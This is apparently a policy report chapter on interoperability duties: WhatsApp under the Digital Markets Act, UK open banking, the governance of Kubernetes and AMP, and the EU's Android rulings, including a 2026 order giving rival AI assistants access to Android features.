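Perhaps the duty has done little because it arrived after people had settled on WhatsApp. In a November 2023 survey by Taş and colleagues, 88% of respondents used WhatsApp, and about half considered it their most important way of communicating.

But a connection is supposed to help in this situation, because a newcomer's customers can then reach people who have no intention of moving. Regulators made dominant phone companies carry calls to and from new competitors, and Bourreau and Krämer agree that it generally worked. Unlike phone customers, WhatsApp users have to search their settings before a rival's customers can message them, and messaging doesn't work as uniformly across services as calls did across phone networks.

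Acting early has not been enough either. The FCC set its condition while video chat was still rare, and Google Talk joined the XMPP federation within six months of launching. A late start probably makes the other obstacles worse. Someone who can already reach nearly everyone she knows on WhatsApp has little reason to look for a setting that connects it to other apps.

### Whether people with several apps need the connection

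Another explanation is that people can already reach everyone by installing more than one app. Chat users in Taş and colleagues' survey had an average of 3.5 services each, not counting email. Signal, Threema and Telegram attracted many users without connecting to WhatsApp.

A connection could even harm an app of this kind. Suppose Clara uses WhatsApp with most of her friends and Signal with five who insist on it. If Signal connected to WhatsApp, she could write to those five from WhatsApp and delete Signal. Signal would lose a user and become slightly less useful to everyone who stayed. Threema's chief executive, Martin Blatter, raised this concern in 2022. In the German survey, 39–42% of those willing to turn on the connection expected to use smaller apps less as a result, and only 13–14% expected to use them more.

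These answers are predictions about a service nobody had tried, and nearly a third of chat users failed a question that tested whether they understood the service. Bourreau and Krämer, who make the fullest case that using several apps can replace a connection between them, had support from Apple, Google and Amazon, as well as from several regulators and smaller companies. Their argument still explains well why established apps have not connected, but it explains less about why newcomers, which had no users to lose, did.

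People who use several chat apps still find it hard to leave the biggest one. Half of the German chat users had an app from outside the large platforms, but only 1% used such apps exclusively. BEREC (2022) likewise found that using several services was common even though a few companies dominated the market. Someone whose friends are mostly on WhatsApp can add Signal at any time, but cannot drop WhatsApp without losing touch with them unless the two apps can exchange messages. The 1% figure may therefore understate how many people would leave if they could keep their contacts.

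Using several AI assistants side by side is a weaker substitute for a connection, because memory and permissions do not carry over between them.

Euroconsumers' *Reimagining interoperability* (2025) blames the poor results on the one-sided duty and proposes requiring all relevant chat providers to connect. This would address Page's old complaint about companies that take without giving, and Clara could leave WhatsApp and still reach her friends. But it would also force Signal and Threema into links they consider unsafe.

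## UK open banking and its required interface standard

Like Meta, Britain's largest banks had little reason to build good connections for their rivals. In February 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ordered nine of them to build such connections to a common standard and at their own expense. The resulting system, open banking, now has millions of users. In the United States, banks and regulators are still arguing over a similar duty and what banks may charge.

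### Why apps asked for bank passwords

Banks have records of what their customers earn, spend and pay in overdraft charges. This information is useful to other firms too. A comparison service, for example, needs to know how often a customer goes overdrawn to tell her which account would be cheapest. Before open banking, a firm that wanted such data usually had to ask customers for their online banking passwords. Its software then logged in as the customer and copied the figures from the screen, a method called screen scraping.

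With a customer's password, a budgeting app that only had to read transactions might also be able to make payments. The bank could not easily tell the app from the customer or a thief. A customer who wanted to cut off one app had to change her password, which also cut off all the others.

The CMA began investigating retail banking in November 2014 and concluded in August 2016 that competition for current accounts and small-business loans was not working properly. Its remedies included data sharing, overdraft alerts and published ratings of each bank's service.

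### What the order required

The CMA's *Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* required nine banks to set up the Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), now Open Banking Limited, to write and maintain the standard. The nine are Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, RBS (now NatWest) and Santander, plus Allied Irish Bank, Bank of Ireland and Danske in Northern Ireland. The standard covers the data format, the login process, the security rules for outside firms and the handling of customer complaints. Because all nine banks use it, a developer can write one connection instead of nine.

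From 31 March 2017, the banks had to publish their branch locations, prices and account terms in a form that software could read. From 13 January 2018, they had to let outside firms read a customer's transactions and start payments, if the customer explicitly agreed.

The banks paid for OBIE in proportion to their UK market shares, starting with £2 million to launch the programme and work out what the rest would require, but they did not control it. According to the CMA's *Explanatory Note*, each bank had a seat on the steering group, and five representatives of financial technology firms, smaber banks and other interested parties had equal votes. The nine banks could still outvote the other five members, so much depended on the chair, an independent trustee whom the CMA had to approve. The trustee could give the banks written instructions, and only the CMA could approve changes to the timetable.

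Access had to be free. When someone suggested that large numbers of requests could disrupt the banks' systems, the CMA replied that OBIE could write fair-use limits into the standard, so no bank needed to set its own.

Free access to bank accounts would be dangerous if any firm could claim it. The order called for a list of approved firms unless regulators already supervised them well enough. In practice the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK financial firms, vets them under separate regulations. Banks therefore do not certify their own competitors, as some phone platforms do. According to the CMA's *Roadmap Completion Decision*, the regulations give regulated firms a legal right to access any payment account that is accessible online, with the customer's explicit consent. The right applies at every bank, not only the nine. A bank can refuse an authorised firm only for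 documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access.

### One request and one payment

Suppose Nadia wants a budgeting app to read her current account. The app shows her which data it would read, and she agrees. The app's server then contacts her bank, proves its identity with a digital certificate and registers a request to read data such as her balance and transactions. Her phone switches to the bank's app, where she logs in with her fingerprint, chooses an account and approves the request. The bank then gives the budgeting app an access token, as in the MCP example. The app never receives her password, and the token does not let it move money.

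Nadia can withdraw her consent in the budgeting app, which must then tell the bank. She can also open a page in her bank's app that lists every firm with access and cut off only this one. The budgeting app must ask her every 90 days whether she wants to continue. Withdrawal stops new requests, but it does not by itself delete what the app has already collected.

For a payment, the request states the amount and the recipient. Nadia approves it in her bank's app, and the money goes straight from her account to the shop's without a card. She can also approve a series of payments within limits, which the industry calls variable recurring payments. For example, a savings app might move whatever she has above £500 into her savings account, up to £200 at a time. According to the CMA's *Retail banking market investigation* page, the regulator made support for these payments mandatory in July 2021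 for transfers between a customer's own accounts.

### Missed deadlines

In April 2019 the CMA, on the trustee's recommendation, issued formal directions to five of the nine banks over delays, mostly in mobile app functions, according to OBIE's *CMA Issues Directions to 5 Banks* (2019). These functions matter because a customer sent to a clumsy web page instead of her banking app may give up. If a bank still failed to comply, the CMA could ask a court for an injunction, and anyone who lost money because of the breach could sue.

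In January 2023 the CMA declared the programme substantially complete. The six largest banks had finished, but Danske was still testing recurring payments, and Allied Irish Bank and Bank of Ireland had not started on them. Basic access took 11 months from the order, and the full programme took almost six years.

OBIE must also keep checking whether each bank's interface follows the standard, how well it performs and how often it is available. Otherwise, a bank could technically comply with the order while providing an interface too slow to use. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking in 2025* charts average response times and reports that performance improved that year.

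The trustee also needed oversight, since one person held a lot of power by chairing OBIE, monitoring the banks and advising the CMA. The CMA's *Update on Open Banking* (2021) describes efforts to strengthen OBIE's corporate governance after an independent investigation.

### Who uses it

| Date | Users | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 1 in 17 consumers and businesses | – |
| June 2022 | Over 6 million | – |
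| March 2025 | 13.3 million, or 1 in 5 | 145 outside firms connected |
| November 2025 | 16.56 million | 32.93 million payments that month |
| June 2026 | – | 2.81 billion requests that month |

Open Banking Limited (2026) describes its November total as "connected users", but it counts connections to brands, so someone who uses three brands may be counted three times. Payment figures are easier to interpret. Payments rose by 53% in a year, according to the FCA's *Open banking*, and Open Banking Limited announced in July 2026 that the total had passed one billion. The June 2026 requests reported in Rolfe's *UK Open Banking passes One Billion payments milestone* average about 1,100 a second.

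Heavy use of open banking does not by itself show that banks compete more. In 2017 the CMA's *Open banking revolution moves closer* forecast that its whole package of remedies, not open banking alone, would save overdraft users an average of £180 a year and other customers £92. TechRound reports that the consultancy EY has since put the economic benefit of open banking so far at £8.3 billion, in a study that Open Banking Limited commissioned. In 2023 the CMA called open banking "a major success in improving competition", citing mainly the number of users and the services available to them.

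Even an accurate count of people who switched banks could mislead, because open banking may make switching less necessary. Nadia can get a better budgeting tool or savings rate from another firm while her salary still goes into her old account. Firms then compete to provide the services around her account, but her bank keeps her deposits.

### The American dispute over fees

Congress gave Americans a right to their financial data in 2010, in section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, and left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau did not finish its rule until October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule would require banks with at least $850 million in assets, and certain other firms, to share 24 months of transactions with any firm the customer authorised. Access would be free, and the largest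 institutions would have to comply in April 2026.

Banks sued over the CFPB's open banking rule, arguing that it endangered privacy and security. Under new leadership, the bureau asked the court to strike down the rule, then withdrew the request and chose to rewrite the rule instead (Moran and Feighery, 2025, *CFPB Seeks Comments and Data on Revised Open Banking Rule*). The court suspended the rule on 29 July 2025. In August the bureau reopened four issues: who may act for a consumer, who should bear the cost, security and privacy.

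JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told data aggregators, which link apps to many banks, that it would charge them for access. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* mentions reports that some banks have put fees into their contracts with aggregators.

Banks have a reasonable case for charging a fee, since a secure interface costs money to run and the firms that use it make money from it. But a bank may compete with the firm it charges, and the size of the fee can then determine whether that firm survives. Suppose a budgeting app with 100,000 customers checks each account four times a day, or 12 million times a month. At a tenth of a cent per check, it pays $12,000 a month, or 12 cents per customer. At one cent, it pays $1.20 per customer, which would ruin an app that earns $1 a month from each. The European Commission tried to rule out fees like the higher one when it barred Microsoft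 from charging for "strategic value".

The CFPB planned a quick interim rule but returned to the slower, formal process in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). By early August it had sent a new proposal to the White House for review but had not published the text, Consumer Finance Monitor reported in *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The bureau was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests, according to a law firm's analysis cited in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. With one free check per customer per day, the budgeting app would still pay for three-quarters of its requests.

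Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep AI agents out of customer accounts, and that lawyers expect litigation. In the UK, an authorised firm could in principle run an agent through the interface that budgeting apps use, within the limits the customer approved. This right does not extend to agents that log in with the customer's password.

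### Why the UK order got further

The UK introduced a binding duty, a funded standards body, monitoring, official vetting and free access at about the same time, so we can't tell from its results how much each one contributed. Comparing the UK with the other cases gives some clues.

The duty was necessary, but it can't fully explain the outcome. American banks can set terms by contract because no such duty is in force there. But AOL and Meta were also under binding duties, and their rivals gained little from them.

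OBIE probably explains much of the difference. Meta designed the connection to WhatsApp itself, and Microsoft wrote its own documentation, though neither company stood to gain from doing the job well. British banks had to fund OBIE, whose chair answered to the regulator. OBIE also had an easier task than Microsoft's engineers, who had to reconstruct how years of old software behaved. It could write a new standard for balances and payments, which look much alike at every bank, and it dealt with only nine banks. The United States has thousands, and the Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* still lists a lack of standardisation among the obstacles there.

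Official vetting removed British banks' best reason for refusing to share account data, which was security. American banks have raised this serious objection in court, but a British bank cannot use it as a general ground for refusing a firm that the FCA has authorised. Moure and colleagues' proposal to give accredited developers access to AI users' data would likewise depend on who accredits them.

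Free access is harder to judge because it let small firms start without negotiating a price with each bank, but it also gives the banks little reason to offer more than the order demands. The free-access rule does not cover recurring payments to other companies, such as energy suppliers, for which Open Banking Limited has announced a commercial scheme. Uncertainty about pricing is still holding back payment firms, according to The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026*.

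The UK also has not tested whether the system can survive without the order. In 2023 the CMA planned to hand OBIE's work to a successor only after it was satisfied that the new body would be financially stable and well governed. In January 2026 Open Banking Limited's chief executive, Henk Van Hulle, was still calling for the right long-term structures.

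## Kubernetes and AMP, two Google projects given to foundations

Britain's open banking standard still depends on a regulator's order, but software companies often give their open projects to non-profit foundations voluntarily, to persuade others that they will not abuse their control. Google did this with Kubernetes, which runs applications across many machines, and with AMP, a format for fast mobile pages. Google's competitors gained a real say in Kubernetes, but news publishers remained dependent on Google for AMP until Google changed the rules of its search engine.

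### What Kubernetes does and why Google gave it away

Suppose a retailer needs ten copies of its checkout program running at all times. Its engineers write that number in a file, and Kubernetes places the copies on whichever machines have room. If a machine running two of the copies fails, Kubernetes starts two more elsewhere. Each copy runs in a container, a package that holds everything the program needs, so the retailer can use much the same setup in its own data centre or on any rented cloud.

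Google engineers began Kubernetes in 2014 and released it under the Apache licence, which A2A also uses. In July 2015, Google's *Kubernetes V1 Released* (2015) announced the first production version and a plan to form the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) with the Linux Foundation. The CNCF accepted Kubernetes in March 2016. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Accepts Kubernetes as First Hosted Project* (2016) lists six initial members of the committee that made the decision. None represented Google, and one had co-created Mesos, a competing system.

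Observers disagreed about Google's motives. Alex Polvi, who ran the container company CoreOS, considered the gift a show of good faith. Business Insider's *Google spearheads an industry group to help developers build web apps* pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft had not joined, and that Google might be trying to promote its own cloud. Forbes (2015), in *Container Competitors Google, CoreOS, Joyent and Docker Join New Linux Club*, said the gift might make the foundation's work "Googley from the outset". These explanations are compatible, since Amazon led the cloud market and a customer whose applications ran on Kubernetes could leave Amazon for Google more easily. Like Anthropic with MCP, Google was a challenger that stood to gain from a shared layer.

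### Why rival clouds could keep it neutral

Once customers wanted Kubernetes, Amazon and Microsoft had reason to offer it, since those customers could otherwise rent it from Google. They also had reason to keep their versions compatible, because much of its appeal was that customers could move between clouds. But selling a product that a competitor controlled would have been risky, so they needed a say in its development.

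They had the means to get one, because both companies could pay engineers to work on Kubernetes and run it in their own data centres for their customers. Google could not cut them off, because a copy of Kubernetes running at Amazon needs nothing from Google. If Google had forced through harmful changes, its rivals could have created a fork and moved their customers to it. A small company's fork would have been much less threatening, because it would have started with hardly any users.

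### Elections and the limit on seats

A seven-member steering committee governs Kubernetes. Its members serve two-year terms, and since October 2019 the project's contributors have elected all of them. Under the election rules, people qualify to vote mainly by making enough contributions in the past year, such as writing code, reviewing it or commenting on problems. Candidates need endorsements from three voters, each with a different employer. They may not campaign under their company's brand, and their employer may not solicit votes for them.

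No company may hold more than a third of the committee's seats, or two of the seven. If an election gave Google three seats, the Google employee with the fewest votes would lose theirs. The limit also applies after job changes and takeovers. If a company with two members on the committee buys a firm that employs another member, one of the three must resign. If none will, all three lose their seats and the project holds a special election.

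Google had two members on the Kubernetes Steering Committee after the 2025 election, the most the rules allow. The other five worked for Microsoft, Red Hat, DaoCloud, Minimus and Defense Unicorns, according to Kubernetes' *Announcing the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results* (2025). Passing a motion takes four votes, so Google's members needed at least two other members to vote with them. The limit is more useful when turnout is low, because a big employer whose staff all voted the same way could otherwise win many seats. Only 308 of 1,547 eligible voters took part in October 2026, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending October 04, 2026* (2026).

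The committee does not make technical decisions, however. The Kubernetes charter leaves them to special interest groups, such as the ones for architecture and testing, and the seat limit does not apply to these groups. A company that pays many full-time engineers can therefore have more influence over the software than its two seats alone would give it.

Contribution figures are a rough measure of that influence. Google and the software company Red Hat together accounted for 83% of contributions before Kubernetes joined the CNCF. CNCF (2019) put their share at 35%, and CNCF's *Project Journey Report* (2023) put it at 46%. Both companies were contributing more than before, but other contributors had increased their contributions faster. The figures do not separate Google from Red Hat. The 2019 figure referred to code, while the 2023 figure included comments and reviews, so the apparent rebound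 may partly reflect this difference.

Other projects at the same foundation have different rules. Istio, which manages traffic between programs, gives nine of its thirteen committee seats to companies in proportion to their contributions. The remaining four go to people from companies that received none of the nine. This rewards companies for contributing, but also gives the biggest contributor the most votes.

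### Conformance tests and the Kubernetes name

The Apache licence allows a cloud company to change its own copy of Kubernetes until applications built for that copy no longer run elsewhere, and elections cannot stop this. Microsoft had done something similar with Java. In November 2017 the CNCF introduced a certification programme to discourage such changes, starting with 32 products, according to the Linux Foundation's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Launches Certified Kubernetes Program* (2017).

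A vendor runs a set of automated tests on its product and submits the results. If the product passes, the vendor may display the "Certified Kubernetes" logo and use "Kubernetes" in a product name, such as "Northgate Kubernetes". The project's architecture group decides what the tests must cover. Vendors must recertify their products each year because Kubernetes keeps changing, as Kubernetes (2017) explained when the programme began.

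The Linux Foundation can enforce this because it owns the Kubernetes trademark. A vendor that fails the tests may still sell its version, but only under another name. Losing the name is a serious penalty for a cloud company whose customers ask for Kubernetes, and the foundation can impose it without the years of litigation that Sun and the regulators went through with Microsoft.

The tests check that the required functions work, but they do not stop a vendor from adding others. If the retailer connects its checkout program to a database that only one cloud offers, it will find that cloud hard to leave even if every Kubernetes product it uses is certified. The penalty also depends on how much customers value the name, so a new protocol that few people have heard of would get less protection from a similar programme.

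### How Google Search spread AMP

Google launched AMP, originally short for Accelerated Mobile Pages, in 2015. A publisher that uses it makes a second version of each article from a restricted set of page elements, which a shared program called the AMP runtime displays. Google then stores a copy on its own servers, in the AMP Cache. When the article appears in search results, the reader's phone can load it from Google before she taps the link, so it opens almost at once. The publisher doesn't learn about readers who never tap, and the page opens under a Google address instead of the publisher's.

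Speed was one reason for publishers to adopt AMP, but a more pressing one was that, from 2016, only AMP pages could appear in the mobile version of Top Stories, a row of news articles in Google's search results. Google handled nearly nine in ten US searches, according to The Markup's *As Antitrust Pressure Mounts, Google to Pull Back Benefit to News Sites* (2020). Most of the roughly 2,000 members of the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, used AMP. The group's general counsel, Danielle Coffey, told The Markup that "they don't really feel there is a choice".

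Many sites gained traffic from AMP, but not always revenue. The alliance reported that AMP pages brought in less revenue, and one member found that readers who arrived through AMP links were 39% less likely to subscribe. The alliance was itself in a dispute with Google, and Google cited a lifestyle site that had done well with AMP. Still, publishers who believed they were losing money on each reader continued to use the format.

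Publishers also depended on others to fix AMP's faults. When a California privacy law took effect in 2020, they found that AMP gave them no way to offer readers the required opt-out from the sale of their data.

### New committees and the same search rule

Until 2018, AMP's technical lead, Malte Ubl of Google, had the final say on what went into the format. That September, Ubl proposed moving this power to a technical steering committee. The AMP Project (2018) described limiting each company to one-third of the seats as an "end goal". When the committee began work in November, three of its seven members came from Google (Ubl, 2018, *AMP Project’s new governance model now in effect*). An advisory committee included publishers and some of AMP's critics, but its advice was not binding.

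In October 2019 AMP joined the OpenJS Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that looks after software for building websites. In the application, advisory committee member Tobie Langel openly described how much control Google still had. Although 78% of contributors worked elsewhere, everyone with the power to approve changes was a current or former Google employee. Most outsiders had worked on a single component or contributed only occasionally, so the 78% figure was a poor guide to who ran the project. Langel also gave some innocent reasons why so few people could approve changes, such as the time it took to learn a complex system and the security risk of letting more people change code that reached about ten billion pages a week.

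Google paid most of AMP's costs, and the AMP runtime shared infrastructure with Google's cache. The OpenJS Foundation (2019) promised a long-term strategy for separating the two by the end of AMP's incubation, the foundation's trial period for new projects. AMP completed incubation in June 2020. EFF (2020) objected that a giant company had built much of the standard itself before coming to the community.

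The steering committee had no authority over Top Stories, because Google decided what appeared in its search results. Google could have kept the AMP requirement even if all seven members had voted to end it.

Google said the requirement was technical because only AMP pages could load in advance while protecting readers' privacy. But Search Engine Roundtable (2020) reported that Google let ordinary pages into Top Stories for COVID-19 news in May 2020. Google could evidently show non-AMP pages there, perhaps with slower loading, so the requirement was at least partly a choice.

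That November, less than a month after the US Justice Department sued it for monopolisation, Google announced that it would end the requirement in the spring. Antitrust pressure may have affected the timing. But Google had indicated in 2018 that it would eventually drop the rule, and it had announced a change for 2021 before the lawsuit, according to Search Engine Land's *AMP won’t be required for Google’s Top Stories section*.

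Google (2021) published its final plan in April. Under it, any page that met Google's news policies could appear in Top Stories from mid-June, with or without AMP. Google also removed the badge that marked AMP pages in search results and made its technique for loading pages in advance available to all websites. The AMP requirement had lasted about five years, including more than two and a half after AMP got its steering committee.

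| | Kubernetes | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Google's committee seats | 2 of 7 in 2025, the most allowed | 3 of 7 in 2018 |
| People who could approve changes | Staff of several companies | Only current and former Google employees in 2019 |
| Key infrastructure | Google began handing over build and test systems in 2018 | Runtime still on Google's infrastructure in 2019 |
| Main pressure to adopt | Customers wanted to use it on different clouds | Publishers needed a place in Top Stories |

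Google's money remained important to Kubernetes too. When Google began handing the build and test systems over to the community, it gave the project $9 million in cloud credits to help pay for them, and it renewed its support in 2020, according to CNCF's *Google’s donation will help further the technical maturity and stability* (2020).

### Merit or vendor control

Kubernetes fits fairly well with Jim Zemlin's claim that dominance in open source comes from merit rather than vendor control. Amazon and Microsoft had the money to build alternatives and strong reasons to avoid a Google project, yet they adopted and helped develop it. Google's reputation and spending surely helped, but neither could force a larger cloud company to take part.

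AMP is a counterexample. An engineer at a major news publisher told The Markup that nobody would have used AMP if only Bing, Microsoft's much smaller search engine, had backed it. A similar format from the Chinese search company Baidu never caught on with US publishers. AMP's speed may have won over some sites, but the Top Stories rule makes it impossible to tell how many would have chosen the format without it.

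Google kept the Top Stories rule for 20 months after AMP joined a foundation, so neutral management did not free publishers from it. Zemlin could reply that AMP had spread before it joined, but that would support only a narrower claim about projects that spread under neutral management.

A single company often does most of the work on a foundation's projects as well. A 2019 count of contributions to CNCF projects by the cloud company Mirantis found that Buoyant, a start-up, had made 84% of those to Linkerd, and Google 77% of those to the database system Vitess (*Google is the Biggest Open-source Contributor to CNCF Projects*, Open Source For You, 2019). This is not capture in itself. Buoyant had no search engine or cloud it could use to push Linkerd on anyone, and the project might not have survived without its engineers.

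### What a foundation adds

A foundation can hold a project's trademark and other legal rights, so the founder can't take them back after a change of management. It also lets competitors work together without handing their code to a rival. These assurances made it safer for Amazon and Microsoft to invest in Kubernetes.

The objection is that the founding company chooses when to give the project away, usually after making the main design decisions, and often remains its biggest funder. A foundation also has no power over its members' other products. This mattered less for Kubernetes because Google's rivals had their own cloud services, whereas publishers using AMP had no comparable substitute for Google Search.

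Kubernetes had both stricter rules and stronger rivals than AMP, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the rivals. A project with a strict seat limit and only weak rivals would be a better test of the rules. Both projects also came from Google, and another company might have treated its foundation better or worse.

The Linux Foundation (2025) called the launch of the Agentic AI Foundation "the same kind of moment" as Kubernetes. The comparison suits a large cloud company, which can run MCP servers for its own customers and pay engineers to work on the protocol. A small toolmaker that gets most of its customers through one AI assistant's directory is in a position closer to that of the publishers who needed a place in Top Stories.

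## Android, from Google's app contracts to the EU order on rival AI assistants

Google gave Kubernetes and AMP to foundations, but it still runs Android. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. Android's code is open, yet for years Google used contracts to limit what phone makers could do with it. The European Commission ruled against those contracts in 2018. In July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android as Gemini, Google's own assistant.

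### Open code and closed services

Any phone maker can change Android's source code and sell phones that run the modified version without asking Google. Such a phone can make calls, take photographs and run apps. But it comes without the Play Store, where most Android users get their apps, and without Google Play services, a set of background programs that many apps use to receive notifications, find the phone's location or log people in. Google keeps the code for both private and licenses them to phone makers on its own terms.

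A fork of Android therefore starts at a disadvantage. A taxi app that relies on Play services for notifications may not work properly on the fork until its developer changes it, and few developers will bother for a phone that hardly anyone owns. Amazon, which put a fork called Fire OS on its tablets, had to run its own app store and find replacements for Google's services.

Google's contracts made forks even harder to sell. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), a press release on the final ruling in the case, describes three kinds of contract. Distribution agreements required a phone maker to pre-install Google Search and Chrome if it wanted the Play Store. Anti-fragmentation agreements let a phone maker install Google Search and the Play Store only if it promised not to sell devices with any version of Android Google had not approved. Revenue-share agreements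 gave phone makers and mobile networks part of Google's advertising income if they did not pre-install a rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

If a company sold ten phones with the Play Store and wanted to try an Android fork on an eleventh, the anti-fragmentation agreement would put the Play Store on the other ten at risk. Hardly any company would risk its whole business on an experiment. Google's rivals had a say in Kubernetes partly because they could have forked it and taken their customers with them. Google got the companies best placed to sell an Android fork to promise not to do so.

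### The 2018 decision and the appeals

On 18 July 2018 the Commission decided that all these contracts were parts of one abuse of a dominant position, which served to protect Google Search and its advertising revenue. It fined Google a record €4.34 billion.

Google appealed, and in September 2022 the EU's General Court upheld the findings on pre-installation and anti-fragmentation but annulled the part about revenue sharing. It cut the fine by 5% to €4.125 billion. *General Court partially annuls European Commission decision in Google Android* (2022), from Google's lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, stresses the Commission's duty to examine alleged exclusionary effects "rigorously".

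On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal. It agreed that people tend to stay with the apps that come with a phone, and that Google had not shown that the quality of its services or users' preferences alone explained their behaviour. It also held that the Commission did not have to work out how the market would have developed without the contracts, or show that the contracts could shut out competitors as efficient as Google. The last point matters for newcomers, because a small search engine has less data to learn from and fewer advertisers, so it may well be less efficient than Google.

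The judges also let stand the rejection of Google's justifications for the anti-fragmentation agreements. Google has a reasonable interest in compatibility, since developers benefit when one app runs on every phone. But a phone maker that sold an unapproved version of Android risked losing Google's apps, whereas a vendor that fails the Kubernetes tests loses only the right to use the Kubernetes name.

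### What changed in the market

Google changed its contracts in October 2018, long before the appeals ended. The change let phone makers in Europe sell phones running Android forks alongside phones with Google's apps. Google also separated the licences for Search and Chrome from the Play Store licence, and began charging for the Play Store licence. In 2020 it added a screen where people setting up a new phone choose a search engine. Rivals had to bid for places on it until Google dropped the auction in 2021.

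None of this loosened Google's hold on search much. Google still has about 90% of the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data*. No phone maker has built a large European business on a fork of Android. Wolters Kluwer's *Alphabet's Second DMA Compliance Workshop* reports that participants at a workshop on Google's compliance with the Digital Markets Act (DMA) also complained that Android offers to "deactivate" some Google apps but leaves their code on the phone.

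People may prefer Google, but the Commission had changed the contracts and left Google's closed services as they were. Huawei's experience suggests how much those services matter. In 2019 US trade restrictions stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use Android's open code, and no European contract prevented it from selling a fork, yet its European sales fell sharply. Later US limits on the chips it could buy worsened the decline, so the missing apps were not the only cause.

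Competition cases of this kind can take a decade to produce remedies, according to Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank. The Android case took more than eleven years from when the formal investigation opened in April 2015 to the final ruling, although phone makers got their new contracts after three and a half years.

### What an ordinary app could not do

Android users can install rivals to Gemini, such as ChatGPT and Claude, from the Play Store. These run as ordinary apps, while Gemini can also use parts of the operating system that ordinary apps cannot.

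*A big win for Android interoperability* (Nibeaudeau, 2026) gives an example from Home Assistant, a free program that controls lights, heating and other household devices. Nibeaudeau develops its Android app, which was supposed to respond to "Okay Nabu" as Gemini responds to "Hey Google". Android listens for Google's phrase in two stages. A small model on a low-power audio chip listens all day, in an isolated process that has no network access and cannot pass on any sound until it detects a likely match. A larger model on the main processor then checks the match.

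Home Assistant's developers found this mechanism by reading Android's source code, but only Google and the phone's manufacturer could use it. They ran their own model on the main processor instead, and battery use for listening rose from roughly 1% to 15%. Their app also needed full access to the microphone, so the phone's green privacy light stayed on permanently. Users had to give up Gemini and make Home Assistant their default assistant, because Android would not otherwise keep the app running after a restart.

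Nibeaudeau's team was free to copy the code that handles wake words, but Google and the manufacturers still refused access to the chip in phones people already owned.

### Article 6(7) and the order of July 2026

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper that runs an operating system to give other developers free and effective interoperability with the hardware and software features that its own services use. The gatekeeper may take measures to protect the system's integrity, but only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Google has had to comply since 7 March 2024.

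Such a broad rule is open to dispute, so the Commission can specify what a particular company has to do. The DMA calls this process specification proceedings and gives the Commission six months to complete it. The Commission opened the proceedings on Android and AI on 27 January 2026, published draft measures for comment on 27 April and adopted its decision on 16 July. The contracts case had taken over three years to reach a decision.

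The proceedings could be quick partly because the Commission did not have to prove that Google had broken the law. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that they also cannot lead to a fine. But the measures are binding, and the Commission can open a separate case if Google ignores them. Later the same month, it showed that it would use this power by fining Google €460 million over its search results and €430 million over its app store rules, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal, says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026).

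The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) lists eleven features in four groups. For five of the features, Google may require an assistant to pass a certification first.

| Group | Feature | What an assistant can do with it | Certification allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Start by voice, even when the screen is off | No |
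| Context | Central access to apps' data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and choose to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unprompted, based on the screen or location | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Follow the microphone, camera, screen and speakers in real time | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Have an app perform a set task, such as sending a message | Yes |
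| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app as a person would, in a separate window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Android's own models | Use the AI models already on the phone | No |
| Resources | Other models | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

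### Ordering dinner

The Commission uses the example of ordering food, which needs something from every group. Suppose Elif is driving home with a navigation app open and wants her usual noodles. She uses an assistant from a start-up, not Gemini.

When she says the assistant's wake word, the phone's audio chip detects it, the larger model confirms it, and the assistant starts without her touching anything. A speech model on the phone can turn her request into text, so the phone doesn't have to send the recording to a server.

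The assistant then has to find out what "the usual" means. If her delivery app keeps past orders on the phone and shares them with assistants, the assistant will find the restaurant and the dish with one search across her apps. Google's services already search this way through a system called AppSearch. Without it, the assistant would have to query each app separately.

The assistant can place the order in two ways. The delivery company may offer a ready-made "order food" task through an Android system called App Functions, which works rather like an MCP tool on the phone. If it doesn't, the assistant can use screen automation. Android opens the delivery app in a separate virtual window, where the assistant finds the restaurant, picks the dish and fills in the address while Elif's screen still shows the map. The Commission mentions only the user's consent for screen automation, so the delivery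 company may have less say over it than over App Functions, where the app's developer chooses what to offer.

Placing the order takes a minute or two, and Android often stops apps that aren't on screen to save power. The rules on background execution let the start-up's assistant keep running under the same conditions as Google's.

If any of these steps fails, Elif has to pull over and order by hand, and next time she will probably ask Gemini. Legal commentator Alba Ribera Martínez similarly argues in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) that a gap at a single stage would make fair competition unrealistic.

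### Eleven features or twelve

By Ribera Martínez's count, which differs from the Commission's, twelve of the thirteen features in the April draft survived. She and the Commission agree that the system for letting any app contribute to Android's proactive suggestions is no longer a separate feature. The Commission's final list does include letting assistants offer their own suggestions, under context-aware intelligence.

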